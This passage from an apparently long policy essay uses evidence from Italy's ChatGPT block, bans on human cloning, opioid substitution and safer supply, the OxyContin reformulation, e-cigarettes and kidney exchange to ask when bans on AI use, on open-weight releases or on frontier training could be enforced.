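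Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make someone in Italy appear to be in another country. On the first working day, a 100-point index of Google searches for VPNs was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would otherwise have expected. Over the week, between 9 and 10 percent more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost two days finding a way back in.

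In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and the headline result disappeared. The new paper covered over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Among programmers with newer accounts, the chance of doing any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them wrong answers that they couldn't spot.

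Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, including the entire block. Italian users' productivity, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposals, fell by 6.4 percent. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2 percent less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users were not significantly affected. The longer period makes this study the better guide to a lasting ban, since four days is very short for a software project. But the two teams also measured output differently, and it isn't clear why their results for beginners conflict.

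The two studies even disagree about whether Italians had other chatbots to turn to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard, which had launched a few weeks earlier, stayed accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, so neither would have been officially available in Italy during the block. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, certainly stayed available. To see whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and 8.5 percent in the others. A smaller drop in the supported languages would be expected if a few people had switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

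Bonabi and colleagues also doubt that VPNs affected their results much, because they got similar numbers for the first week alone, when they assume few people had started using one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which weakens this argument. If many Italians got around the block, those who actually lost access to ChatGPT probably lost more than 6.4 percent of their output.

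Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT was a weak test of a ban on use, and it did not test a ban on development, because OpenAI could keep building new models. ChatGPT remained legal in neighbouring countries, so Italians could use a VPN to appear to be in one of them. If every government banned a model, a VPN would have no permitted country to connect to. Programmers would have more reason to evade a block now than in 2023, because they can hand whole tasks to AI agents.

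Many companies prohibit VPNs on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so people probably evaded the block mostly on private devices. A ban that is easy to evade therefore restricts careful organisations the most, and those organisations are unlikely to be the most dangerous users.

### Why nobody seems to have cloned a person

Human cloning is a more encouraging precedent for supporters of a ban. In February 1997 the world learned of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and governments rushed to outlaw human cloning before anyone had tried it. In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely knew of no cloned baby, although scientists had been cloning human embryos for nearly seven years and a Chinese group had produced two cloned monkeys. Clonaid, which a religious cult had founded, claimed 14 cloned children by 2004 but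 allowed no independent tests.

Legal bans don't fully explain why no one is known to have cloned a human. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) recounts how the United Nations General Assembly, after four years of argument, settled for a nonbinding resolution in March 2005. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* describes a later United Nations University report that counted more than 50 countries with bans, not including the United States. Many countries never banned human cloning, so a determined cloner could have gone to one of them, but as far as anyone knows, none did.

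A substitute may be part of the explanation. Researchers had wanted cloned embryos mainly as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. In 2007 they learned to make similar cells from ordinary human cells, usually skin, which was much simpler and required no eggs or embryos. That removed much of the scientific reason to clone human embryos, but it didn't meet the demand from grieving parents who wanted a copy of a lost child or billionaires who wanted a copy of themselves. Greely says he doesn't know why nobody has tried to supply them. China's three-year prison sentence for He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos that became babies, may have scared off some scientists. Cloning is also inefficient. The Chinese group needed about 80 embryos to get two live monkeys, so a human attempt would probably require many eggs and several willing women.

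The comparison between cloning and AI is weakest on rivalry between countries. A cloned child gives a country no advantage over its neighbours, so no government has to fear falling behind in cloning.

The proposed treaty on human cloning failed because some governments wanted to outlaw all cloning and others wanted to allow it for research. The United Nations University report concluded that a binding ban on cloned babies had the best political chance if countries could still permit tightly controlled research. A treaty against superintelligence could fail in a similar way if some governments tried to extend it to AI products that others wanted to keep.

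### When a ban on AI could hold

Governments can enforce a ban more easily when few people can make the product and when making it takes inputs that inspectors can find. Enforcement is also easier if demand is weak, if people can satisfy it in another way, or if most of the public wants the ban to succeed. Prohibition had few of these advantages for long, while the bans on cloning had most of them. We can't judge how much each condition matters from a handful of famous cases, but we can use them to separate three activities that people often group together as "AI".

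A ban on using AI would have many of Prohibition's problems. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users as early as November 2023, and using it takes only a browser. Few people would report a colleague for asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. A government can still order suppliers to cut off its citizens, as Italy did. If the supplier's own government joined in, evasion would be much harder, but users could then turn to open-weight models.

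Stopping people from running open-weight models would be harder still. Copying published parameters costs almost nothing, and people can run the copies in private. If Miron is right that cheap evasion kept illegal alcohol affordable, the problem is worse for open-weight models. The largest models need expensive hardware, so inspectors might find companies that run them at scale, but they would be unlikely to find a small model on a desktop computer. A ban on publishing new open-weight models would be more likely to work, because far fewer organisations can train a good one. Old copies would remain as dangerous as ever, but they would gradually become less attractive than newer supervised products. That would happen only if developers in every country stopped publishing new models.

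Training the largest models is the easiest of these activities to ban. Few companies can do it, and they depend on the concentrated chip industry and the large, visible data centres that Miotti describes. A big project also needs many employees, any of whom could report it, so Roth's point about social support applies inside the company too. Customers would lose less than drinkers did in 1920 because they could keep using existing models.

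But the few organisations that want to train these models want to very badly. Roth, discussing payments to kidney donors with Thought Economics, said that most Americans mildly favour being more generous to donors, but opponents feel strongly, so no sensible candidate campaigns on it. AI companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake could have the same advantage over a public that mildly favours a ban. Governments that fear a rival's AI may be even harder to persuade, and a state could host a project banned elsewhere or run one in secret.

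Inspectors would at least be looking for a few enormous sites instead of thousands of speakeasies, but they would have much less room for error because they would have to find every one. If training projects become easy to hide within a few years, as Miotti fears, inspectors will lose the visibility that now makes a ban enforceable.

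## Evidence from opioids and nicotine

A ban leaves some people looking for a replacement, and a safer substitute helps only if they use it and suffer less harm. Researchers have tested whether substitutes meet these conditions more thoroughly for opioids and nicotine than for almost anything else, because many people use these drugs and deaths are easy to count.

### Methadone and buprenorphine

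Heroin, fentanyl and painkillers such as OxyContin all activate the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells that affects pain, pleasure and breathing. Heroin acts within minutes and wears off within hours. With regular use, the body adapts, so users need more to get the same effect and have cramps, vomiting and intense cravings when the drug wears off. Many end up taking it several times a day mainly to avoid withdrawal. An overdose kills by slowing breathing until it stops, and someone who buys powder of unknown strength can easily take too much.

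*Opioid agonist treatment* replaces the short-acting drug with a long-acting one, usually methadone or buprenorphine. An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor. Patients typically take methadone by mouth once a day. It builds up slowly and lasts about a day or longer, so it holds off withdrawal and craving without producing much of a high. Since tolerance to one opioid carries over to others, heroin also has less effect on someone already taking methadone. Buprenorphine activates the receptor only partially, so beyond a certain dose, taking more hardly slows breathing any further. It also binds so tightly that it keeps most other opioids off the receptor.

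Santo and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 randomised trials and 36 cohort studies of about 750,000 people in total. Patients died less than half as often during opioid agonist treatment as outside it, with a rate ratio of 0.47, according to The Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*. Fewer overdoses explain only part of the difference. The NHS's *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality and Specific Causes* reports that deaths from suicide, alcohol, cancer and cardiovascular disease were also rarer during treatment.

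Leaving treatment is dangerous. Potts notes in a summary of the review that patients' death rate was six times as high in the four weeks after they left treatment as during it, and stayed about twice as high after that. Tolerance fades quickly, so a former patient who goes back to the old dose of heroin may die. There is also some risk at the start of treatment. Santo and colleagues found that patients in their first four weeks on methadone died at almost twice the rate of patients who had been on it longer, although this was not true of buprenorphine.

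The main objection is that people often leave treatment because their lives are in crisis, and some of them would have died anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but the 15 trials had only 3,852 participants, too few to measure deaths precisely. Other estimates vary. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* found that patients in New South Wales between 2012 and 2018 died at a rate of 0.84 per 100 person-years during treatment, about 30 percent lower than the rate of 1.21 after it. *Mortality, Causes of Death, and Predictors of Death among Patients*, a 19-year Norwegian study, found a death rate 2.31 times as high off treatment as on it, but with only 200 patients the true figure could be anywhere from no difference to nearly five times. The effect could well be smaller than the pooled figure suggests, but it would take a lot of bias to explain all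 of it.

Methadone works well as a substitute because it removes much of the reason for taking the opioid it replaces. It isn't especially safe in itself, and a person who isn't used to opioids can die from a dose that a patient takes every morning.

### Safer supply in British Columbia

Many people who use opioids decline this treatment, and some still want to get high. In March 2020 the Canadian province of British Columbia began offering them a closer substitute for street drugs, which by then were mostly fentanyl of unpredictable strength. Doctors and nurse practitioners could prescribe free pharmaceutical opioids, usually hydromorphone tablets. A patient could get up to 14 tablets a day, often to take home. The province called this *prescribed safer supply*, and later *prescribed alternatives*.

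*Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality* (Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues, 2024) matched 5,356 people who received these opioids with 5,356 who hadn't but who were similar in age, housing, income support, past overdoses and many other things in official records. It then compared deaths week by week until August 2021. In the week after receiving at least one day's supply, recipients were 61 percent less likely to die of any cause and 55 percent less likely to die of an overdose. For those who received four or more days' supply, the reductions were 91 and 89 percent.

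The larger benefits from more tablets are what we'd expect if the tablets protect people. But someone who collects tablets on four days of a week is probably having a steadier week than someone who collects them once, and people having steadier weeks are less likely to die. Slaunwhite and colleagues adjusted for differences that appeared in the records, but the records can't include everything. About half of each group was also on methadone or a similar treatment. Among people who had gone without such treatment for a month, the estimated benefit was similar but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

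Oddly, recipients were no less likely to visit a hospital or emergency department for an overdose. If the tablets really prevented nine in ten fatal overdoses, they should have prevented many non-fatal ones too. Perhaps recipients were more willing to seek help, which would prevent deaths but add visits.

In *British Columbia’s Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2024) looked at the whole province instead, comparing it with Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had no such policy, before and after March 2020. By early 2022, British Columbia had 3.2 more hospital admissions for opioid poisoning per 100,000 people each quarter than expected from the comparison. They call this a 63 percent increase, though relative to their starting rate of 5.7 it is 56 percent. They found no significant change in deaths, but the plausible range was from a fall of 1.3 per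 100,000 to a rise of 4.5. The starting rate was 4.5, so deaths could have fallen by about a quarter or doubled.

The same team then extended the data to the end of 2023 and compared British Columbia with a weighted mix of six provinces. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025) found a 33 percent increase in admissions while safer supply was the only new policy, and a 58 percent increase in 2023, when the province had also decriminalised possession of small amounts of drugs. The estimated effect on deaths was again too uncertain to support a conclusion.

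Safer supply began in the same month as the pandemic, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for how strict each province's restrictions were, and in their first study the increase in admissions was slightly larger when they left out the first pandemic year. But they had no data on street drugs. If fentanyl became more dangerous more quickly in British Columbia than elsewhere, admissions would have risen faster there even without safer supply.

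### How both findings can be true

Safer supply could have both saved recipients' lives and increased hospitalizations across the province. Only 7.6 percent of the people with an opioid use disorder in the records Slaunwhite and colleagues used received it, so even a large benefit to recipients would be hard to see in provincial totals.

A rough calculation shows how hard the tablets' benefit would be to detect across the province. Recipients had 19 fatal overdoses in the weeks after a supply. If the tablets cut the risk by 55 percent, there would have been about 42 without them, so the tablets would have prevented about 23 over 17 months, or about four per quarter. That is less than 0.1 per 100,000 residents each quarter. The provincial estimate is uncertain by several deaths per 100,000, so Nguyen and colleagues could not have detected a benefit of this size.

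The extra admissions, which Nguyen and colleagues later estimated at about 93 per quarter, may have been mostly of people who never had a prescription. In *White Paper Providing an Economic Framework for Thinking Through Possible Effects* (2024), a report for the province's health officer, drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins explains how this could happen. He imagines a man named Mark who spends $40 of his $50 daily income on street opioids. Safer supply then offers Mark hydromorphone with a street value of $40 for $4.

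If Mark takes the hydromorphone and nothing else, his risk of overdose falls sharply and he has $36 more a day for food and rent. But he might take street drugs as well and still spend $40 a day on opioids. Then he buys only 10 percent less from his dealer, so the displacement ratio is 0.1, and his risk falls only if a day's hydromorphone is less than a tenth as dangerous as a day's street drugs. His risk falls by 5 percent if the hydromorphone is a twentieth as dangerous, and rises by 10 percent if it is a fifth as dangerous.

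Mark can also sell the tablets for $40 and buy 90 percent more street opioids than before. The effect on total harm depends on who buys the tablets. If a fentanyl user takes them instead of fentanyl, that person gets the benefit that was meant for Mark. If a teenager buys them out of curiosity, one more person is at risk, and Mark is worse off as well.

Actual recipients seem to be spread across these cases. Caulkins cites a study in which 38 of 42 people interviewed were still using fentanyl, although much of the research finds that recipients use less of it. Caulkins argues that research on recipients alone cannot establish whether the policy is good for society. Similarly, a supplier of safer AI cannot establish whether its product is good for society by studying only its own customers.

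### The dispute over diversion

Nobody knows how many recipients sell their tablets. *BC government announces steps to tighten safe supply program* reports that in early 2025 the opposition Conservatives released a Ministry of Health presentation, according to which a "significant portion" of the prescribed opioids never reached the intended patients. Filter's *Documents Show BC Knew Safe-Supply Diversion Was Negligible* reports that officials in the province's public safety ministry had privately called the tablets' role in the illegal drug supply negligible.

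Both could be right, because the fentanyl market is so much bigger. Caulkins thought the programme might be large enough to lower the street price of hydromorphone in the province, but found it very small compared with the trade in illegal opioids. A 2024 review quoted in Drug War Facts' *Safe Supply / Safer Supply Programs* also found no substantial change in deaths involving prescription opioids such as hydromorphone. Resale could still cause harm, because sellers may spend the money on fentanyl, and a death from that fentanyl wouldn't count as a hydromorphone death.

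Recipients have a reason to sell their tablets. If a tablet sells on the street for $1.50 more than the patient paid, Caulkins calculates that a day's supply of 14 tablets brings a profit of $21, which may not be worth the trip, but a week's supply brings $147. Clean needles didn't create this problem because a syringe cost about a dollar on the street when the first exchanges opened. Giving them away reduced the cost of injecting heroin by about 1 percent.

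In February 2025, the province decided to require patients to take their tablets in front of a health professional, starting with new patients. *Government provides update on pharmacy investigations, prescribed alternatives* (B.C. Ministry of Health, 2025) also mentions allegations against more than 60 pharmacies in an investigation into kickbacks and other illegal activity. The rule covered all patients from December 30, according to a later release by the B.C. Ministry of Health (2025). Prescribers can make exceptions for some patients, such as stable ones who have jobs or live far from a pharmacy (B.C. Ministry of Health, *Access to Prescribed Alternatives in British Columbia*, 2025).

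Supervision should stop most resale, but it also makes the programme less attractive to people who don't resell their drugs. Advocates and drug-policy experts criticised the change at the time, as CTV News reported in *Harm reduction advocates, drug policy experts decry province's tightening on safe supply*. The number of people getting hydromorphone through the programme fell from more than 4,500 in March 2023 to about 2,200 in July 2025. The new rule can't explain the whole drop, because the programme had been shrinking for nearly two years before the province announced it. People who left may have moved on to better treatment or gone back to fentanyl.

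Leaving a safer-supply program may also make it harder to stay on methadone. *Opioid Coprescription Through Risk Mitigation Guidance and Opioid Agonist Treatment Receipt* followed people who were on methadone or a similar treatment when they first received safer-supply opioids. Those who got at least four days' supply in a week were 46 percent more likely to be receiving methadone or a similar treatment the following week. So for some patients safer-supply opioids seem to complement methadone, though critics had feared they would draw people away from it.

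The province concedes in its own policy document that hydromorphone doesn't meet many clients' needs as a substitute for street drugs. A tablet that can overwhelm someone new to opioids may do little for a person who uses fentanyl every day. Stronger drugs would replace more fentanyl, but they would also be worth more to dealers. Suppliers of powerful AI models who vet users and log their activity face a similar problem, because the models that legitimate users most want are often the ones that others would most like to obtain.

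### Making OxyContin harder to abuse

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma tried to make its OxyContin pill safer by replacing it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which the body is supposed to absorb over about twelve hours, but users could crush the original pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. The new version worked just as well for patients in pain, but many people who misused OxyContin wanted a pill they could crush, and heroin was cheap and widely available.

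Cicero and colleagues surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence between 2009 and 2012. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* reports that fewer of those who entered treatment after the change had been using OxyContin, and more had been using heroin.

That could have been a coincidence, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states. Every state got the new pill at the same time, but it had a bigger effect in states where more people had been misusing the old one. Those states had the largest falls in OxyContin misuse and the largest increases in heroin deaths. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* repeats the finding about heroin deaths in its account of the crisis.

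Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Those deaths climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Evans and colleagues estimated that for each prescription opioid death the reformulated pill prevented, there was one more death from heroin.

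At the same time, the authorities were closing down "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone, which probably also pushed some users towards heroin. The closures don't easily explain the sudden change in the month after the new pill appeared, but they could account for some of the later deaths.

A harder pill might also have prevented new addictions. That benefit would take years to show up in the death rate, and so far it has been hard to find. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that deaths from fentanyl later rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. They think the new pill helped the illegal market grow. According to *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, prescription opioids were the leading cause of opioid overdoses until 2010, followed by heroin until 2013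 and fentanyl after that.

The old OxyContin was dangerous, but it was a safer substitute for heroin because its users knew how much they were taking. Purdue in effect withdrew it from the people who misused it without offering them a replacement, while people who accepted methadone treatment had a substitute for the drug they were giving up.

### E-cigarettes

People smoke largely for the nicotine, but the tar and gases in the smoke cause most of the deaths from smoking. An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour without burning tobacco. Unlike a nicotine patch, it also keeps much of the habit, including inhaling and exhaling.

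*Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials. In an earlier edition, smokers who got nicotine e-cigarettes were 88 percent more likely to stop smoking than those who got usual care, across nine studies with 5,024 participants. They were 46 percent more likely to stop than smokers who got e-cigarettes without nicotine. The commentary *E-cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* gives these figures and adds that e-cigarettes worked better than patches, gum and other nicotine replacements.

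These percentages make the benefit seem larger than it is, because few smokers succeed in any one attempt. E-cigarettes led to about four more quitters per hundred people than patches and gum did. A Canadian review of 17 trials, *Effectiveness of e-cigarettes as a stop smoking intervention in adults*, describes the benefits as small or moderate. The trials also provide little evidence about people who buy an e-cigarette in a shop with no plan to quit smoking.

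Sales figures cover everyone, but they are harder to interpret. From 2017 to 2019, as e-cigarettes became common in the United States, cigarette sales fell up to 16 percent below what earlier trends predicted. In *Sales of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Cigarette Sales*, each extra unit of e-cigarettes sold per person was associated with 1.4 fewer packs of cigarettes. Something else, such as a change in attitudes to smoking, could have affected sales of both.

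### What happened when states restricted flavours

Several American states have restricted the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes, mainly to protect young people. These restrictions are a useful test of substitution because they show what people do when the safer product becomes less appealing.

*Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* draws on a survey of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. After the restrictions, daily vaping was 3.6 percentage points lower than expected without them, and daily smoking was 2.2 points higher. For every five fewer daily vapers, there were 3.1 to 4.4 more daily smokers, depending on the survey weights.

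That gives a displacement ratio of about 0.6 to 0.9, far higher than York's ratios for clean energy. The restrictions would have reduced total harm in this age group only if vaping were at least 60 percent as harmful as smoking, which is well above most estimates. The researchers expect e-cigarette taxes to have the same drawback, because several earlier studies also found that young people treat the two products as substitutes.

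The extra smokers are counted relative to states without restrictions. Smoking among young people was falling everywhere, but more slowly in the states that restricted flavours. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* found a similar pattern, except among the youngest group in 2023, but notes that smoking in states with restrictions may already have been too rare to fall much further. A review of research up to May 2022, *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, includes two studies in which cigarette sales rose after restrictions and one in which they fell.

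When states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes, many vapers switched to tobacco flavour. In Washington, New York and Rhode Island, the increase in tobacco-flavoured sales equalled 41 to 49 percent of the overall fall in e-cigarette sales, according to *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*. When Massachusetts banned all e-cigarettes for a few months, sales of every flavour fell.

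The best argument for such restrictions concerns young people who would never have smoked. They aren't replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes, so any harm from vaping is additional. *Vaping among adults in England who have never regularly smoked* (Jackson et al., 2024) found that the share of these adults who vaped rose from about 0.5 percent before 2021 to 3.5 percent in 2024. Among those aged 18 to 24, about one in seven vaped.

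Restrictions do seem to deter some young people from vaping. The review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* describes a study in which the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who took up vaping roughly halved in states with flavour bans. The share did not fall significantly among those aged 12 to 17, probably because they were already buying e-cigarettes illegally.

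A separate question is whether vaping leads young people to smoke. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of American high-school students who vaped reached 27.5 percent in 2019 and fell to 7.8 percent by 2024. Smoking also fell over those years, from 5.8 to 1.7 percent. It might have fallen faster without e-cigarettes, but it's hard to believe that vaping turned a large share of these students into smokers.

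If vaping is a tenth as harmful as smoking, it reduces total harm as long as more than ten of every hundred vapers would otherwise have smoked. Nearly ninety of the hundred could be people who would otherwise have used nothing. Vaping would harm these people, many of them teenagers, while benefiting only the would-be smokers. A government could reasonably reject that tradeoff even though total harm is lower.

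### "Light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies had offered smokers a safer product once before. "Light" and "low-tar" cigarettes, which became popular in the 1970s, had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The official test used a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and by that measure the cigarettes delivered much less tar.

People smoke differently from the machine. A smoker who gets too little nicotine takes bigger and more frequent puffs, or smokes more cigarettes. Many also covered the holes with their fingers or lips without realising it. *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) followed more than 900,000 Americans and found that those who smoked low-tar or very-low-tar filter cigarettes were as likely to die of lung cancer as those who smoked medium-tar ones.

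A light cigarette that is as harmful as an ordinary one reduces total harm only if it displaces more than one ordinary cigarette. Each light cigarette probably displaced less than one, because many worried smokers switched to them when they might otherwise have quit. In 2006 an American judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had known light cigarettes were no safer and had sold them to keep these smokers from quitting. American law has banned the word "light" on cigarette packs since 2010.

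### What applies to AI

The restricted programming system could prove less safe in use than in testing, as light cigarettes did when smokers covered the holes in the filter. In a safety test, the engineers would read every repair before approving it. At work, with forty repairs waiting and a deadline at noon, they might approve them all unread. A test of the software alone would miss this, so auditors need to observe how customers use it.

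The history of OxyContin is a warning about restricting a popular AI product when something worse is easy to get. Some customers would accept the approval step, but those who mainly wanted repairs to go in overnight might switch to an open-weight model with no log and no supplier watching for misuse. The restriction could still be worthwhile, but its supporters would need to know how many customers would switch, and to what.

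Other parts of the evidence don't transfer well to AI. Opioids and cigarettes mostly harm the people who use them, so each person who switches to a safer substitute reduces the harm, even if nobody else switches. That doesn't hold for a catastrophe that a single AI system could cause.

Demand for heroin was also much easier to meet with a substitute than demand for AI would be. Heroin users' craving comes from a receptor that scientists understand, and methadone acts on the same one. A software company that wants cheaper programmers and a government that wants cyberweapons have no such shared mechanism for a substitute to act on. And a patient on the right dose of methadone doesn't keep wanting more, whereas a company that is pleased with its AI system may soon want a more capable one.

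Researchers can measure how dangerous a drug is by counting deaths. Slaunwhite and colleagues counted 24 deaths in one group and 207 in the other within 17 months, though this didn't settle the argument. Researchers may be able to count the deleted files, security breaches and bad repairs caused by AI agents in a similar way. They can't do this for superintelligence, because the first harm they could count might be a catastrophe.

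Leakage could also be much worse for AI than for drugs. A patient in British Columbia could sell at most 14 tablets a day, and each could be used only once. Someone who steals a model's parameters can give away any number of copies, and the supplier can't get them back.

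## Evidence from kidney transplants

Some heroin users turn down methadone because it doesn't feel like heroin. Patients with kidney failure have no such reason to refuse a donated kidney, which works as well as one bought from a stranger, but there aren't enough donors. Kidney transplants therefore show what happens when a lawful substitute is as good as the illicit product but scarce.

### The shortage

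When a person's kidneys fail, a dialysis machine can filter the blood instead, usually in long sessions several times a week. A transplant generally gives the patient a longer and better life than dialysis does. Most people have two kidneys and can live with one, so a kidney can come from a living donor as well as a dead one.

About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). American surgeons performed 28,377 kidney transplants in 2025, 116 fewer than in 2024 (Stieber, *Kidney Transplants Drop Amid Increased Organ Donation Oversight*, 2026). In 2024, 3,743 adults died on the waiting list and another 4,901 were removed because they had become too sick for surgery, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

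In 2024, 29.3 percent of the kidneys that surgeons removed from dead donors for transplant, roughly 9,000 organs, never reached a patient. Many came from old or unhealthy donors and would probably have failed sooner than average. Even so, about 64 percent of patients who received kidneys from the lowest-rated group were alive with a working transplant five years later.

A higher price would normally increase supply, but paying people for organs is illegal everywhere except Iran (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2016, *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority*). Other countries have had to look for unpaid kidney donors, and some of their patients have gone abroad to buy a kidney.

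### Kidney exchange

Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but their body would reject it. Suppose Anna needs a kidney and her husband, Ben, wants to give her one. Ben has type A blood and Anna has type B, so her immune system would attack his kidney. In another city, Carla also needs a kidney. She has type A blood, and her brother David, who wants to donate to her, has type B. If the rest of their tissue matches too, Ben can give his kidney to Carla and David can give his to Anna. Both women then get a transplant without anyone paying for a kidney.

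Surgeons typically do all four operations at once. If Ben donated first, David could change his mind after Carla received her kidney. Anna would then have no transplant and no donor to offer anyone else, and no court would make David give up an organ.

A chain avoids this problem by starting with someone willing to donate to a stranger. Suppose Eve donates to Anna. Ben then donates to Carla, David donates to the next patient whose own donor doesn't match, and so on until the last donor gives a kidney to someone on the ordinary waiting list. The operations can be weeks apart because each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If Ben backs out after Anna's transplant, the chain breaks, but Carla still has David and can join another exchange.

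Alvin Roth, an economist who studies repugnant transactions, helped design these exchanges. In 2024 they accounted for 23.4 percent of the 6,419 American transplants from living donors, or about 1,500. They helped many patients by rearranging gifts that people already wanted to make, but they made up only about 5 percent of all American kidney transplants, and a patient with no willing donor can't enter a swap.

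### Israel's law against buying kidneys abroad

For years, Israeli health insurers paid for transplants in other countries even when the kidney had been bought. The number of Israelis who had kidney transplants abroad rose from 60 in 2001 to 155 in 2006, according to *Promoting organ donation by prioritizing registered donors in organ allocation* (Lavee, 2021).

In March 2008, Israel's parliament outlawed buying, selling and brokering organs, even for operations abroad, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Boas (2023) writes in *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* that the criminal penalties were not aimed at patients or sellers. Insurers could still pay for a transplant abroad, but only if it was legal there and nobody had bought the organ.

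Transplants abroad fell to 89 in 2008, 55 in 2009 and 35 in 2011. These counts include lawful operations, so they don't show exactly how much of the illicit trade continued. The Israeli law probably wasn't the only cause of the decline, because the Philippines, once a popular destination, also ended almost all transplants for foreigners during those years.

Supply at home was slow to make up for the drop in transplants abroad. *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased- and living-donor kidney transplantation* (Ashkenazi, Rahamimov and colleagues, 2013) compared the three years before the law with the three years after it. In a typical year after the law, Israelis had about 100 fewer transplants abroad and only 22 more from living donors at home. The waiting list grew from 540 people in 2008 to 733 in 2011 (Wasser, Boner and colleagues, 2018, *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization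 facilitating live donor kidney transplantation*).

The government had hoped that dead donors would make up the difference. Many Orthodox Jews don't accept that a person whose heart is still beating can be dead, so parliament passed a second law with a definition of brain death that it hoped rabbis would endorse. Some did, but influential ones refused. The new procedure also hindered donation. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* (Berzon, 2018) reports that the number of doctors qualified to declare brain death fell from 210 to 102, and that some hospitals lacked the equipment for the required tests.

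Israel also began giving registered donors priority for transplants. Jacob Lavee, a heart surgeon, pushed for the rule after a patient at the top of the list for a heart admitted he would refuse to donate a relative's organs. Since April 2012, people who registered at least three years before joining the waiting list have received extra priority points. People who have donated an organ, or whose close relative donated after death, get more.

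Stoler and colleagues found that families agreed to donation in 45.0 percent of cases from 1998 to 2010 and in 55.1 percent from 2011 to 2015, after publicity for the rule began. The number of dead donors per million Israelis hardly changed, averaging 9.0 a year in the five years before and 9.2 in the five years after. Stoler and colleagues put more weight on consent, because other things also affect the number of donors. That seems fair, especially given the trouble with declaring brain death, but more consent helps patients on dialysis only if it leads to more transplants. Wasser and colleagues report more encouraging figures. Kidney transplants from dead donors numbered at most 87 a year up to 2010 and reached 115 in 2016.

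Living donors made a much bigger difference. Their number rose from 78 in 2010 to 222 in 2016, mostly because of Matnat Chaim ("Gift of Life"), a charity founded by Yeshayahu Heber, a rabbi who had received a kidney. It arranged four transplants in 2009 and 127 in 2016. Nearly all its donors are religious Jews who give to strangers, and some of its support came from the same rabbis who rejected brain death. Donors may choose what kind of person gets their kidney, and Boas says that most insist on a Jew, so the larger supply didn't help all patients equally.

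By 2016 the extra living donors in Israel more than made up for the drop in transplants abroad, and the waiting list had levelled off at around 850. But most of that drop had happened by 2010, before living donation rose sharply. From 2011 to 2016 the number of living donors nearly doubled, yet Israelis still had between 33 and 50 transplants abroad each year. Cutting off the insurers' money seems to have shrunk the trade, while the new donors mainly helped people whom the law would otherwise have left on dialysis.

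### The buyers who remained

Some of the trade later appeared in Kenya. In DW's *Kidneys for cash* (2025), a former employee of Mediheal Hospital in Eldoret said that Israeli patients began arriving in 2022 and Germans in 2024, and that each paid up to $200,000. Young Kenyan men said they had sold kidneys there for as little as $2,000. One was promised $6,000 and got $4,000, which he spent on a phone and a car that soon broke down. Brokers offered some sellers $400 for each new seller they recruited.

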